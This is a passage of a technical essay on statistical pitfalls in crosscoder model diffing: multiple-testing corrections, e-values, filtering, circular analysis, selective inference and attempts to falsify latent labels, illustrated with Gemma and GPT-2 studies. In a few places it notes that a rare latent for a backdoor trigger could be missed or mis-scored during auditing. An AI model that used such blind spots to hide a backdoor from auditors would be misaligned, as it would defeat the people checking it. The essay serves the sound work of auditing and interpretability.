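Proteomics avoids this difficulty because its decoys are made-up sequences. The closest equivalent for a crosscoder would be the exclusive latents from a null experiment, such as comparing the base model with a copy trained further on web text. If this produced 60 latents exclusive to the copy, and the same procedure produced 265 for the chat model, the estimated false share would be 23%. Minder and colleagues report that, on one high-end GPU, collecting activations takes about 8 hours per model and training a crosscoder takes about 10. For a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, the null experiment would therefore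 take less than a day of computing beyond the extra training.

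## Testing thousands of latents at once

A null experiment estimates how much of a list is false, but it doesn't show which entries to trust. To choose entries, a researcher can compute a p-value for each latent and accept those with p-values below some threshold. However, the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries have 73,728 latents, and that many tests produce a lot of low p-values by chance.

If a latent does not differ between the models, its p-value has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05. So if none of the 73,728 latents differed, about 3,686 would still have p-values below 0.05. That is more than the 3,176 chat-only labels that the original type of crosscoder produced on Gemma.

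How serious this is depends on the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a latent is exactly equally strong in both models, a test with enough text will reject it for nearly every latent, and correcting for 73,728 tests changes little. If the hypothesis is that a latent's strength in the base model is at least a fifth of its strength in the chat model, a shared latent with a ratio of 1 is almost never classed as chat-only by chance. The false entries then come from latents near the limit of 0.2. If 3,728 latents had a ratio of exactly 0.2 and the other 70,000 were shared, about 186 would be wrongly classed as chat-only at the 5% level, which is still more than the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

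### Two ways to count errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability that a list of findings contains at least one false one. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing a p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 73,728 latents, the threshold becomes about 6.8 in 10 million. Each unaffected latent passes with at most this probability, and the chance that any of them passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is no more than 0.05. This holds however the tests are correlated.

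Rare latents can't pass such a low threshold. In the test that swaps the two models' activations document by document, a latent active in $n$ documents can't have a p-value below $1/2^n$, so it needs at least 21 documents to pass, even if it is stronger in the chat model in every one. A researcher who samples swaps at random would need almost 1.5 million to reach a p-value this low.

The false discovery rate is more lenient than the family-wise rate. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025) defines it through the false discovery proportion, the number of false findings divided by the total number of findings. The rate is the average of this proportion over all the datasets a researcher might have collected. An auditor who plans to examine every latent on a list can usually tolerate a few false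 ones. If a safety argument rests on one latent, the family-wise rate is the better choice.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the standard way to control the false discovery rate in 1995. For $m$ tests and a target rate $q$, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th p-value with the limit $qk/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is at or below its limit.
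4. Accept that latent and all those with smaller p-values.

Here are ten made-up p-values with a target of 5%:

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Limit, $0.05k/10$ | Within its limit? | Estimated false share, $10p/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | 0.048 |
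| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.180 | 0.035 | no | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.040 | no | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.600 | 0.045 | no | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.050 | no | 0.85 |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the procedure accepts the first five latents, including the third, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. Six latents would pass without correction, and only two would pass with Bonferroni.

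The last column shows why the procedure works. If the researcher accepts every p-value up to 0.024, at most $10 \times 0.024 = 0.24$ unaffected latents should pass on average. Five latents pass, so the estimated share of false positives among them is $0.24 / 5$, or about 5%. The procedure accepts as many latents as it can while keeping this estimate within the target.

### q-values and the local false discovery rate

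The estimate of 0.24 assumes that all ten latents are unaffected, which is too pessimistic if some really differ. Storey and Tibshirani therefore multiply by an estimate of the unaffected share, $\hat\pi_0$. As *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* gives it, the formula amounts to

$$q(p) = \frac{m\,\hat\pi_0\,p}{\#\{\text{p-values} \le p\}}$$

Unaffected latents have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while affected ones mostly have low p-values. In the example, two p-values lie above 0.5. There should be about as many unaffected latents below 0.5, which makes four in total, so $\hat\pi_0$ is 0.4. The sixth latent's estimated false share falls from 0.068 to 0.027, and it now joins the list. (Ten p-values are far too few for a reliable estimate of $\hat\pi_0$, but 73,728 would be enough.)

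*MultipleTesting.com*, a paper describing an online tool for these corrections, defines a latent's q-value as the lowest false discovery rate at which the latent would still make the list. Storey's method probably adds little in model diffing because most latents are shared, so $\hat\pi_0$ is close to 1. If the null hypothesis is a ratio of at least 0.2, shared latents have p-values near 1, and $\hat\pi_0$ can even exceed 1.

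A q-value describes a whole list, so it can understate the chance that the weakest entries are false. Suppose a list has 100 latents, of which 90 each have a 1% chance of being false and 10 each have a 41% chance. The expected number of false entries is $0.9 + 4.1 = 5$, so the last latent on the list has a q-value of about 0.05, even though its own chance of being false is 41%. That 41% is its local false discovery rate, the relevant number for an auditor about to spend a week on a single latent. The local rate is harder to estimate precisely because the researcher has to know how the scores of truly different latents are distributed.

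### When latents are active together

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have some forms of positive correlation. Latents are often correlated, because several can respond to the same passage or each represent part of the same concept. Even where the guarantee holds, correlation can produce a list with many more false positives than expected.

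If 1,000 unaffected latents are always active together, they all have the same p-value. The largest limit in the procedure is the target, 0.05, so the latents either all pass or all fail. In 95% of datasets, their p-value is above 0.05 and the list is empty. In the other 5%, all 1,000 pass. The false discovery rate is exactly 5%, but a researcher with one of the bad datasets gets 1,000 false findings.

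Kanduri and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They analysed simulated and real biological datasets in which no feature truly differed between the groups, which they ensured in the real datasets by shuffling the group labels. More than 95% of the datasets on DNA methylation, which record chemical marks along the genome, gave no findings, but in some of the others up to 20% of all features were false findings. In data on metabolites, the small molecules that cells produce, the share was sometimes about 85%. A long list of findings is therefore weak evidence that any of them are real, although many researchers assume it is strong evidence.

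Splitting can add false entries to the list even when the difference is real. Suppose chat-tuning strengthened one concept and the dictionary divides that concept among 90 latents. With a false discovery rate target of 10%, a list containing these 90 true entries can also contain about 10 false ones from unrelated latents. If a single latent had represented the concept, the list would rarely have contained any false entries. Researchers could reduce this problem by grouping latents that are active on the same tokens and testing each group once.

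The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is valid under any form of dependence between the tests. It divides every limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 2.9 for ten tests and 11.8 for 73,728. In the ten-value example, it accepts only one latent, fewer than Bonferroni. When Kanduri and colleagues compared corrections, it produced fewer and smaller bursts of false findings than Benjamini-Hochberg but missed more real differences.

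Resampling is less conservative because it accounts for correlations between latents, so 1,000 latents that always move together count as roughly one test. The researcher resamples documents as when estimating a standard error, but recomputes every latent's statistic on the same draw and records the largest deviation from the original values, measured in standard errors. After a few thousand draws, the 95th percentile of these largest deviations gives a threshold that controls the family-wise error rate.

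### e-values

An e-value is a kind of betting score used in place of a p-value. It is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, it averages at most 1. Its probability of reaching 20 or more is then at most 5%, since a higher probability would push the average above 1.

Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, each document is equally likely to activate a latent more strongly in either model. The researcher starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the chat model is stronger, and halves it whenever the base model is stronger. The average factor is 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If the chat model is stronger in 20 documents in a row, the score reaches about 3,300.

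The e-BH procedure adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to these scores. It sorts them from largest to smallest and accepts the top $k$ latents, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th score is at least $m/(qk)$. At a 5% target, a latent accepted alone out of 73,728 needs a score of about 1.5 million, which takes 36 favourable documents in a row, compared with 21 under Bonferroni. If 134 latents are accepted together, each needs a score of only about 11,000, which takes 23 documents.

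In return for this stricter standard, e-BH is valid under any dependence between latents. Researchers can also watch the evidence accumulate and stop whenever they like, as Ly, Boehm and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. Doing this with ordinary p-values would raise the error rate. Early stopping is most useful when each observation takes a lot of computation, as when researchers have to rerun a model with one latent removed.

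### Leaving latents out before the test

Discarding unpromising latents before testing leaves fewer tests, so each one faces a less strict threshold. Dead latents, which are never active in the sample, can always be discarded because they provide no data to test. Latents that are very rarely active have almost no chance of passing. Biologists discard weakly expressed genes in the same way, and *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to analysing gene expression, advises doing so before correcting for multiple testing.

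Other filters can invalidate the correction. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) shows that the correction stays valid only if the filter is equally likely to keep an unaffected gene whatever its p-value. In 1,000 simulated datasets, removing genes with a low average signal or a low overall variance hardly affected the false discovery rate. Removing genes with a small difference between the groups raised it, and removing more of them raised it further.

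To see why in an extreme case, suppose 10,000 latents are equally noisy and none differs between the models. A researcher keeps those whose estimated difference exceeds 1.64 standard errors in either direction, which leaves about 1,000, all with p-values below 0.10. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 10% target then accepts all of them.

A filter on the number of documents that activate a latent is therefore safe, because it doesn't depend on which model is which. A filter on the relative norm difference compares the two models, so testing only the latents labelled chat-only can have the same effect as in the example, unless the labels and the tests come from separate text. Van Iterson and colleagues suggest checking any filter by shuffling the group labels, applying the filter, and seeing whether the remaining p-values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1.

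Filtering out rare latents before testing often helps only a little. Removing 20,000 of the 73,728 latents would raise the Bonferroni threshold only from 6.8 to 9.3 in 10 million. Filtering can also do more harm than good, since a latent for a backdoor trigger could be among the rarest in the dictionary. Dictionary training already favours common features. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones, and no statistical correction can recover a feature that has no latent.

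### What interpretability researchers have tested

Several recent papers apply these methods to latents or neurons. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for latents related to sentiment in film reviews. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in the small model Pythia-70M and created a knockoff of each. A knockoff is an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents as its original but adds no information about the sentiment.

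A classifier then used all 1,024 originals and copies to predict whether a review was positive. Each latent's score $W_j$ is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight. An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates the number of false positive ones. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

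$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

The reasoning is the same as for decoys in proteomics. The method selected 129 of the 512 latents, which had been legitimately chosen by their activity alone, without using the sentiment labels. The guarantee is less secure because Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, whereas many latents are zero on most inputs and never negative. The classifier may therefore have been able to tell copies from originals for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Failing the test also doesn't show that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, as he concludes.

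*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026) used e-values to test whether a model needs a latent. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Khera compared GPT-2 small's performance with and without each of 89 candidate latents, and e-BH selected six at a 5% target. The e-BH formula implies that each of the six had an e-value of at least 297. Five of them had published interpretations that fit the task.

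Knockoffs selected no latents on the same data. The threshold rule may be part of the reason. Because of the 1 in its numerator, the rule selects either at least 20 latents or none at a 5% target, so it would return an empty list if only six were relevant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies similar anytime-valid methods to interventions on GPT-2 small, but puts confidence intervals around overall results instead of selecting latents.

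The design closest to model diffing comes from economics. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,033 people read one of two versions of a tweet and explained why they thought its author had joined a campaign against defunding the police. He ran the answers through Gemma 2 2B and a public dictionary of latents, removed the dead ones, and tested whether each of the remaining 12,005 was active in the same share of answers from both groups. He set the thresholds for these tests by resampling.

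Two latents passed under strict family-wise control. Carlson then relaxed the criterion so that the probability of five or more false findings stayed below 5%, and 11 passed. Several of the 11 overlap, such as those for mentions of an article and for reading an article that influences someone's beliefs, so the experiment produced fewer than 11 separate findings. The relaxed criterion also allows up to four of the 11 to be false.

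Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, worked with single neurons in medical language models. They flattened the learned pattern of weights through which a neuron affects the rest of the network, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer to exam questions. A neuron counted as important if the reduction was more than 2 standard deviations above the average for random neurons. About 2.3% of unimportant neurons should pass this threshold by chance. With up to 512 candidates per model, that is at most 12 neurons, so in a model with 66 selected neurons, at most 18% are expected to be false positives. Across the six fine-tuned models, this bound ranged from 18% to 27%. These bounds assume that the random neurons' scores are roughly normally distributed.

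The same test selected 38 to 66 neurons in the fine-tuned models and only 9 to 31 in the base models. This difference is not enough to conclude that medical training created important neurons. If the base models had about as many candidates as the fine-tuned ones, chance alone could account for 10 to 12 of their selected neurons, enough to explain the entire smallest set. A neuron can also pass narrowly in one model and fail narrowly in the other without differing much between them. The researchers call the base sets weakly identified and draw no conclusion from their overlap with the fine-tuned ones.

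None of these four papers tests whether a latent or neuron differs between two models:

| Work | Null hypothesis for each latent or neuron | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | It adds nothing to the prediction of sentiment | Positive and negative reviews in one model |
| Khera | The model does the task as well without it | One model with and without the latent |
| Carlson | It is active equally often in both groups | Two groups of texts in one model |
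| Shreyas and colleagues | Altering it matters no more than altering a random neuron | One model before and after the alteration |

Carlson's method would need the least adaptation. The researcher would give the same documents to the base and chat models, instead of giving two groups of texts to one model. Each document would supply one value per latent, $P_k - 0.2\,Q_k$, where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the document's base and chat terms in the Latent Scaling ratio. The researcher would then resample whole documents to set a threshold for all the latents at once.

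### Claims about whole categories

Researchers often summarise a list of latents by category and conclude, for example, that tuning added safety features. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used a BatchTopK crosscoder to compare Gemma 2 9B's chat version with a copy trained further with SimPO, a method that uses human preferences between answers. No latent had a relative norm difference below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the direct comparison found no latents specific to either model.

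They then trained two more crosscoders, one comparing the base model with the chat model and the other comparing the base model with the SimPO model. They found 113 latents specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. The language model Claude 3 Opus sorted these latents into 30 categories within seven classes. They compared the percentages and report that SimPO increased safety mechanisms by 32.8% and instruction-following by 151.7%.

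The published percentages match exact fractions of 112 and 89 latents, so a few latents apparently received no category. The counts behind the percentages are small. The last column of the table adds a p-value that the paper doesn't report, from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the category had nothing to do with the model:

| Category | Chat model, of 112 | SimPO model, of 89 | Reported change | p-value |
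|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% | 0.36 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% | 0.59 |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% | 0.41 |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% | 0.39 |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% | 0.39 |

None of these differences would be significant even if it were the only one tested, and the researchers examined dozens of categories and classes. The 32.8% increase in safety comes from one extra latent and a shorter list. These p-values are also too low, because the two lists come from separately trained crosscoders, and retraining with a new seed could easily add or remove a few latents. The categories also came from the SimPO latents. These counts are not evidence that SimPO changed how the model handles safety, though it may well have.

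Biologists normally test such claims with gene-set enrichment. They check whether a list of differing genes contains more members of some known group, such as the genes involved in inflammation, than a random list of the same length would. They draw the random list from a background set, normally every gene they tested. Suppose 2% of a crosscoder's 73,728 latents concern safety. A random list of 134 latents would contain about 2.7 of them on average. If the chat-only list, also 134 latents long, contained 10, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about 0.0004.

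This test also requires labelling a large sample of the other latents, using the same categories and a labeller who doesn't know which latents are chat-only. These background latents should be active about as often as the listed ones. Exclusive latents tend to be active more often than shared ones, so if safety latents are also active more often, they would be over-represented on the list for that reason alone.

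The simple version of the test also treats the members of a group as independent, which they aren't. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* measured correlations within gene sets across 202 datasets, including studies of cancers, cell lines and sex differences. Genes in the same set were generally more correlated than randomly chosen genes, whatever the experiment was about. When one member of a set reaches the list by chance, others tend to reach it too. With 100 latents in a category and an average correlation of 0.05, the variance of their combined score is about six times what it would be if they were independent.

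Biologists usually address this by shuffling samples between the conditions, which preserves the correlations between genes, and counting how often the category scores at least as high as it did in the real data. For a claim about SimPO in general, the samples would be training runs. A researcher could train five SimPO runs and five control runs, fit a crosscoder to each, and directly compare the percentages of safety latents in the two groups.

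### Artefacts that pass every correction

All of these methods assume that the p-values are correct. They limit findings due to chance, but not errors that would recur in every sample.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, for example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 of the sentences about two people and an object, and tested which of 24,576 latents behaved differently when the model failed. With Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni, 146 latents passed. The strongest had an average activation of 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes, and its public label referred to cryptographic keys.

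The latent was responding to the word "keys". In 45 of the sentences, the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of those. Removing the latent did not improve accuracy on these sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In repeats of the analysis on five random sets of sentences, the same latent ranked first only once. The association was far too strong to be chance, so it rightly remained significant after correction, but it was not evidence that the latent caused the failures.

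Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe a similar gap between association and effect. For the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", they used their selection method with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction to choose 39 latents in Gemma 2 9B. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. They picked this example after the main analysis. Across four models, however, sets of latents chosen by their estimated effect on the output changed it more than sets chosen by association. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also finds that a latent's association with a concept predicts its causal role only imperfectly.

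In model diffing, Complete Shrinkage is an error of this kind because it recurs with every random seed. If a researcher trained the original type of crosscoder many times and tested whether each latent's base direction was shorter than its chat direction, more runs would only make the p-values smaller. With enough runs, most of the 2,132 false chat-only labels on Gemma could be statistically significant even after a Bonferroni correction.

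## Finding and testing a latent on the same data

Reusing data can produce tiny p-values even when there is nothing to find, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't help. Suppose a researcher draws 100 numbers from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, splits them at the median, and runs a t-test between the halves. The upper half averages about 0.80 above the centre and the lower half about 0.80 below it, a difference of 1.60. Each half has a standard deviation of only 0.60, so the standard error of the difference is

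$$0.60\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.12$$

and t is about 13. The p-value is around $10^{-23}$, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for every latent in the Gemma dictionaries, although there was only ever one group. The t-test assumes that the researcher formed the groups without looking at the numbers.

Finding and testing an effect on the same data is known as circular analysis or "double dipping" (*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*). Biologists do it when they sort cells into clusters by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. In a simulation in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022), each of five genes had the same distribution in all 500 cells. After a standard algorithm divided the cells into two clusters, all five genes had low p-values.

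Crosscoder training resembles clustering. It fits directions, and rules for when they are active, to a particular set of activations. If the researcher then scores the latents on the same activations, the scores partly measure how good that fit is.

### Scoring latents on their training text

Minder and colleagues computed the Latent Scaling ratios for Gemma 2 2B on 50 million of the 200 million tokens in the crosscoders' training set. Each crosscoder went through that set twice. The crosscoders show no sign of overfitting overall. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained 87.6% of the variance on held-out validation text and 86.6% on training text. The original type also did at least as well on validation text as on training text.

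These averages mostly reflect common latents, so they could hide overfitting in rare ones. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction of length 1. The rest of each activation has a squared length of 20 and is unrelated between the models. If training sets the latent's chat direction to the average of the $n$ chat activations on which it is active, that direction also contains a little of the unrelated part of each one. On those same tokens, the leftover matches the chat activations but not the base ones, and the ratio becomes

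$$\nu = \frac{1}{1 + 20/n}$$

| Training tokens on which the latent is active | Ratio on training text | Ratio on new text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

Real base and chat activations resemble each other much more than this, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it still makes rare shared latents look more chat-specific than they are. Most of the 134 chat-only latents are probably active often enough that the effect doesn't matter, but a latent for a backdoor trigger might not be. Recomputing the ratios on validation text would settle the question, and Minder and colleagues report that the calculation takes only about six hours per crosscoder on one high-end GPU.

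### When new text does not help

If the researcher with the 100 numbers draws 100 more and splits them at the old median, the t-test again gives about 13, because each new number's value still determines its group. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, point out that tests after clustering have the same problem even when the researcher defines the clusters on one dataset and tests them on another.

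A crosscoder can have this problem too, because its encoder reads both models' activations to decide how active a latent is. On new text, the same activations therefore determine which tokens count and what the ratio is. Suppose both models contain 1.0 of a direction on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The ratio then depends on the rule that the encoder has learned:

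- If the latent's activation is the amount by which the chat model exceeds the base model, the ratio is 0.67.
- If it is the amount by which the chat model exceeds its own average, the ratio is 0.92.

In both cases the true averages are equal, but no amount of new text would bring the ratio to 1. An autoencoder trained on the difference between the models has the stronger bias built in. A crosscoder doesn't have to learn either rule, but its training doesn't prevent it from doing so.

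To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the tokens without using either model's activations. For example, a language model could mark the passages in new documents that fit a latent's label, and the researcher could compare how strongly the direction is present in each model's activations on those passages. This tests the label and the latent together, so a ratio near 1 might only mean that the label was wrong.

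### Choosing and naming the best latents

Ranking latents and keeping the few with the lowest ratios uses the same data again. Those ratios are partly low by chance, so they would usually rise on new text.

This is the winner's curse, and Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured how much damage it does. They simulated data with no signal, a medium signal or a strong one, and counted how often ordinary 90% confidence intervals contained the true value:

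| What the researcher selected | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest of many estimates | 0.9% | 78% | 89% |
| Two clusters to compare | 37% | 86% | 91% |

With a strong signal, the right candidate wins nearly every time, so selecting it introduces almost no bias. This applies to a latent with a ratio near 0 on thousands of documents, but not to one that only just made the list. Bonferroni intervals account for the number of candidates but don't fully solve the problem. In a similar simulation with one true winner, they contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won.

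Naming a latent from its strongest examples is also a form of selection, since the label may not fit the weaker ones. Minder and colleagues read passages at five levels of activation, which is better than reading only the strongest, and proposed a meaning. They then wrote their own prompts to confirm or refine it. A label refined this way needs to be tested on new prompts, because the earlier ones helped produce it. For their automatic labels, they used 30 activating passages to write each label and 30 others to score it.

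The published examples are selected too. A latent for complex ethical questions, from the original type of crosscoder, has a reconstruction ratio of 0.59, above the researchers' limit of 0.5. They say they kept it because it was interesting and they had found it early in the analysis. Selecting examples is fine for illustration, but readers can't use a table of selected examples to estimate what share of the latents are meaningful.

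### Splitting the text

The simplest remedy is to train the crosscoder on one set of documents, choose and label latents on a second, and compute the final ratios on a third. The researcher should keep each document within a single set, and preferably keep all transcripts built from the same template in the same set. The researcher can browse the second set informally as much as they like, because this doesn't involve the third.

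Splitting the data reduces statistical power, which is a problem for biologists because every patient is expensive. A researcher comparing two models can usually collect more text cheaply, so splitting is a problem only for rare latents. In one of the 2026 simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, the held-out data sometimes contained no member of a selected group, and the confidence interval then ran from minus infinity to infinity. A latent that was active in five training documents may likewise be active in none of the new ones, leaving its ratio on new text unknown.

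A more demanding check is to train a second crosscoder on different documents and match its latents to those of the first. Starting both from the same weights would make it less likely that a latent goes unmatched because of the random seed rather than the documents. A match still wouldn't rule out errors that recur in every run, such as Complete Shrinkage or the bias from an encoder that reads both models.

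### Splitting each measurement

Biologists who cluster cells can't avoid circularity by holding out some of the cells, because they need the held-out cells' gene activity to assign them to clusters. The 2022 paper by Neufeld and colleagues proposes count splitting, which divides every measurement instead. If a cell has ten molecules from a gene, the biologist tosses a coin for each molecule to place it in a training set or a test set, which might put six in training and four in test. Both sets contain every cell. The biologist finds the clusters in the training counts and compares gene activity between them in the test counts.

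If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting independent events, the two sets are independent. The researchers tried the method on stem cells developing into heart muscle, looking for genes whose expression changed along an estimated path of development. On 10,000 cells from all stages, count splitting found largely the same genes as reusing the data. The 2,303 cells collected before development began should have shown no such genes. Reusing the data still produced false positives on these cells, while count splitting kept them at the expected rate.

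The two halves are independent only if the counts are Poisson. If the variance is twice the mean, their correlation is one third. As the variance grows further relative to the mean, the method ends up no better than reusing the data.

Activations are continuous and can be negative, so there are no molecules to divide. A version for normally distributed data, called data thinning, adds random noise $\zeta$ to part of a measurement $Y$ and subtracts it from the rest:

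$$Y_1 = \varepsilon Y + \zeta \qquad\qquad Y_2 = (1-\varepsilon)Y - \zeta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the information used for selection. If $Y$ has noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the researcher gives $\zeta$ a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2$, the covariance of the two parts is

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(\sigma^2 - s^2)$$

The parts are independent only if $s^2$ equals the true noise variance, $\sigma^2$. But a model's activation on a given text has no random noise apart from rounding, so $\sigma^2$ is essentially zero. Anyone who knew the activation and one part could calculate the other exactly. The researcher could instead treat the variation between tokens as noise, but would then need to know how the 2,304 numbers in each model vary together. Sparse features also make that variation far from normally distributed.

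### Allowing for the selection

Selective inference uses all the data and adjusts the p-value for how the groups were chosen. A t of 13 is very unlikely by chance if the groups were chosen in advance, but ordinary if they were made by splitting the sample at the median. The researcher therefore compares it only with results from other samples split in the same way. Gao and colleagues derived exact p-values of this kind for hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) gets more powerful tests by adding randomness to the merging.

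These calculations require an exact description of how the data led to the selection. That is impractical for a crosscoder trained on 200 million tokens, and for a person browsing latents until one looks interesting. It is feasible for a simple cut-off, though, if the estimates are roughly normal. Take two latents that are on a list because their estimated ratios, both 0.15, fell below 0.2:

| Standard error | Ordinary upper 95% bound | Bound allowing for the cut-off |
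|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The first bound rises so much because a latent with a true ratio of 0.7 would rarely make the list, but when it did, its estimate would usually be just below 0.2. Neufeld and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that such intervals can be extremely wide when a candidate barely qualifies. When a latent's estimate is imprecise, as the first one's is, collecting new text is a much better option.

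### Deciding in advance

Fixing the cut-offs before seeing any results removes another kind of selection. The counts depend so heavily on the cut-off that a researcher who picks it afterwards can make the list long or short.

Carlson uses a public dictionary trained on other text and tests every latent that is active in his sample, so he doesn't need to split his data. He suggests that researchers register their choice of dictionary before the analysis, so that they can't try several and report only the most favourable result. A public dictionary for the base model would work for model diffing, but it has no latent for a direction that is new in the chat model.

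Registration can't undo what researchers already know about a familiar model pair. Much of this literature uses Gemma 2 2B, so people have probably chosen some methods and cut-offs because they worked well on it. A pair that nobody has analysed before would be a fairer test.

### Trying to break a label

New text is most informative when designed to prove a label wrong. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, note that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and test them on sentences that closely resemble those that activate the latent.

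Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that seem to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they compared latent activations on worked solutions and other reasoning traces with activations on ordinary web text. They then selected the 100 latents with the largest difference, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

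They had reason to expect that the latent that best separates the two kinds of text might represent only a word. Suppose reasoning text always adds 1.0 along one direction, for a word such as "wait", while the reasoning itself adds varying amounts along 100 other directions, with a combined squared length of 1. Each of those amounts is then only about 0.1. A sparsity penalty that reduces every amount by 0.2 leaves 0.8 for the word but, by their theorem, at most about 5% of the rest.

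To test this, the researchers inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or phrases into web text that involved no reasoning. Across the combinations, between 45% and 90% of the latents became at least slightly more active (d of 0.2 or more). The results for mathematics problems show how much this varied:

| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
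|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

They then examined 248 of the latents with negligible effects. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the latent detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the latent above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept it below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind. The researchers classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature and 236, with high confidence, as false leads. The latents typically responded to openings such as "Let's break down" and formal phrases such as "We are given".

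This is strong evidence against naming latents from a contrast between two sets of text. It is weaker evidence that the models have no reasoning features, and Ma and colleagues say that reasoning could be spread over many latents. The insertion results also involve some selection, because each latent is classed by its strongest effect among several ways of inserting the words. This selection could inflate the small effects but is less likely to explain the large ones.

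The figure of 0 out of 248 is hard to interpret without a control. Given ten rounds of search, a capable language model might find three exceptions to almost any label. Running the same procedure on latents with uncontroversial labels, such as "French text", would show how often it rejects a good label. Researchers could then apply it to chat-only latents. For the latent that responds to false statements by the user, the counterexamples would be true statements in nearly the same words and false statements in unfamiliar wording.

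## Differences that come from the data, the chat format or the scale of activations

Most of the supposed reasoning latents turned out to respond to phrases that often accompany reasoning, such as "Let's break down". When two factors vary together like this, a difference that seems to come from one may come from the other, which statisticians call confounding. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because the two factors will still occur together.

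A chat model differs from its base model in several ways at once, so lists of chat-only latents can have the same problem. In biology, the problem is often a batch effect, a difference caused by how or when a laboratory processed its samples.

### Ancestry and processing date

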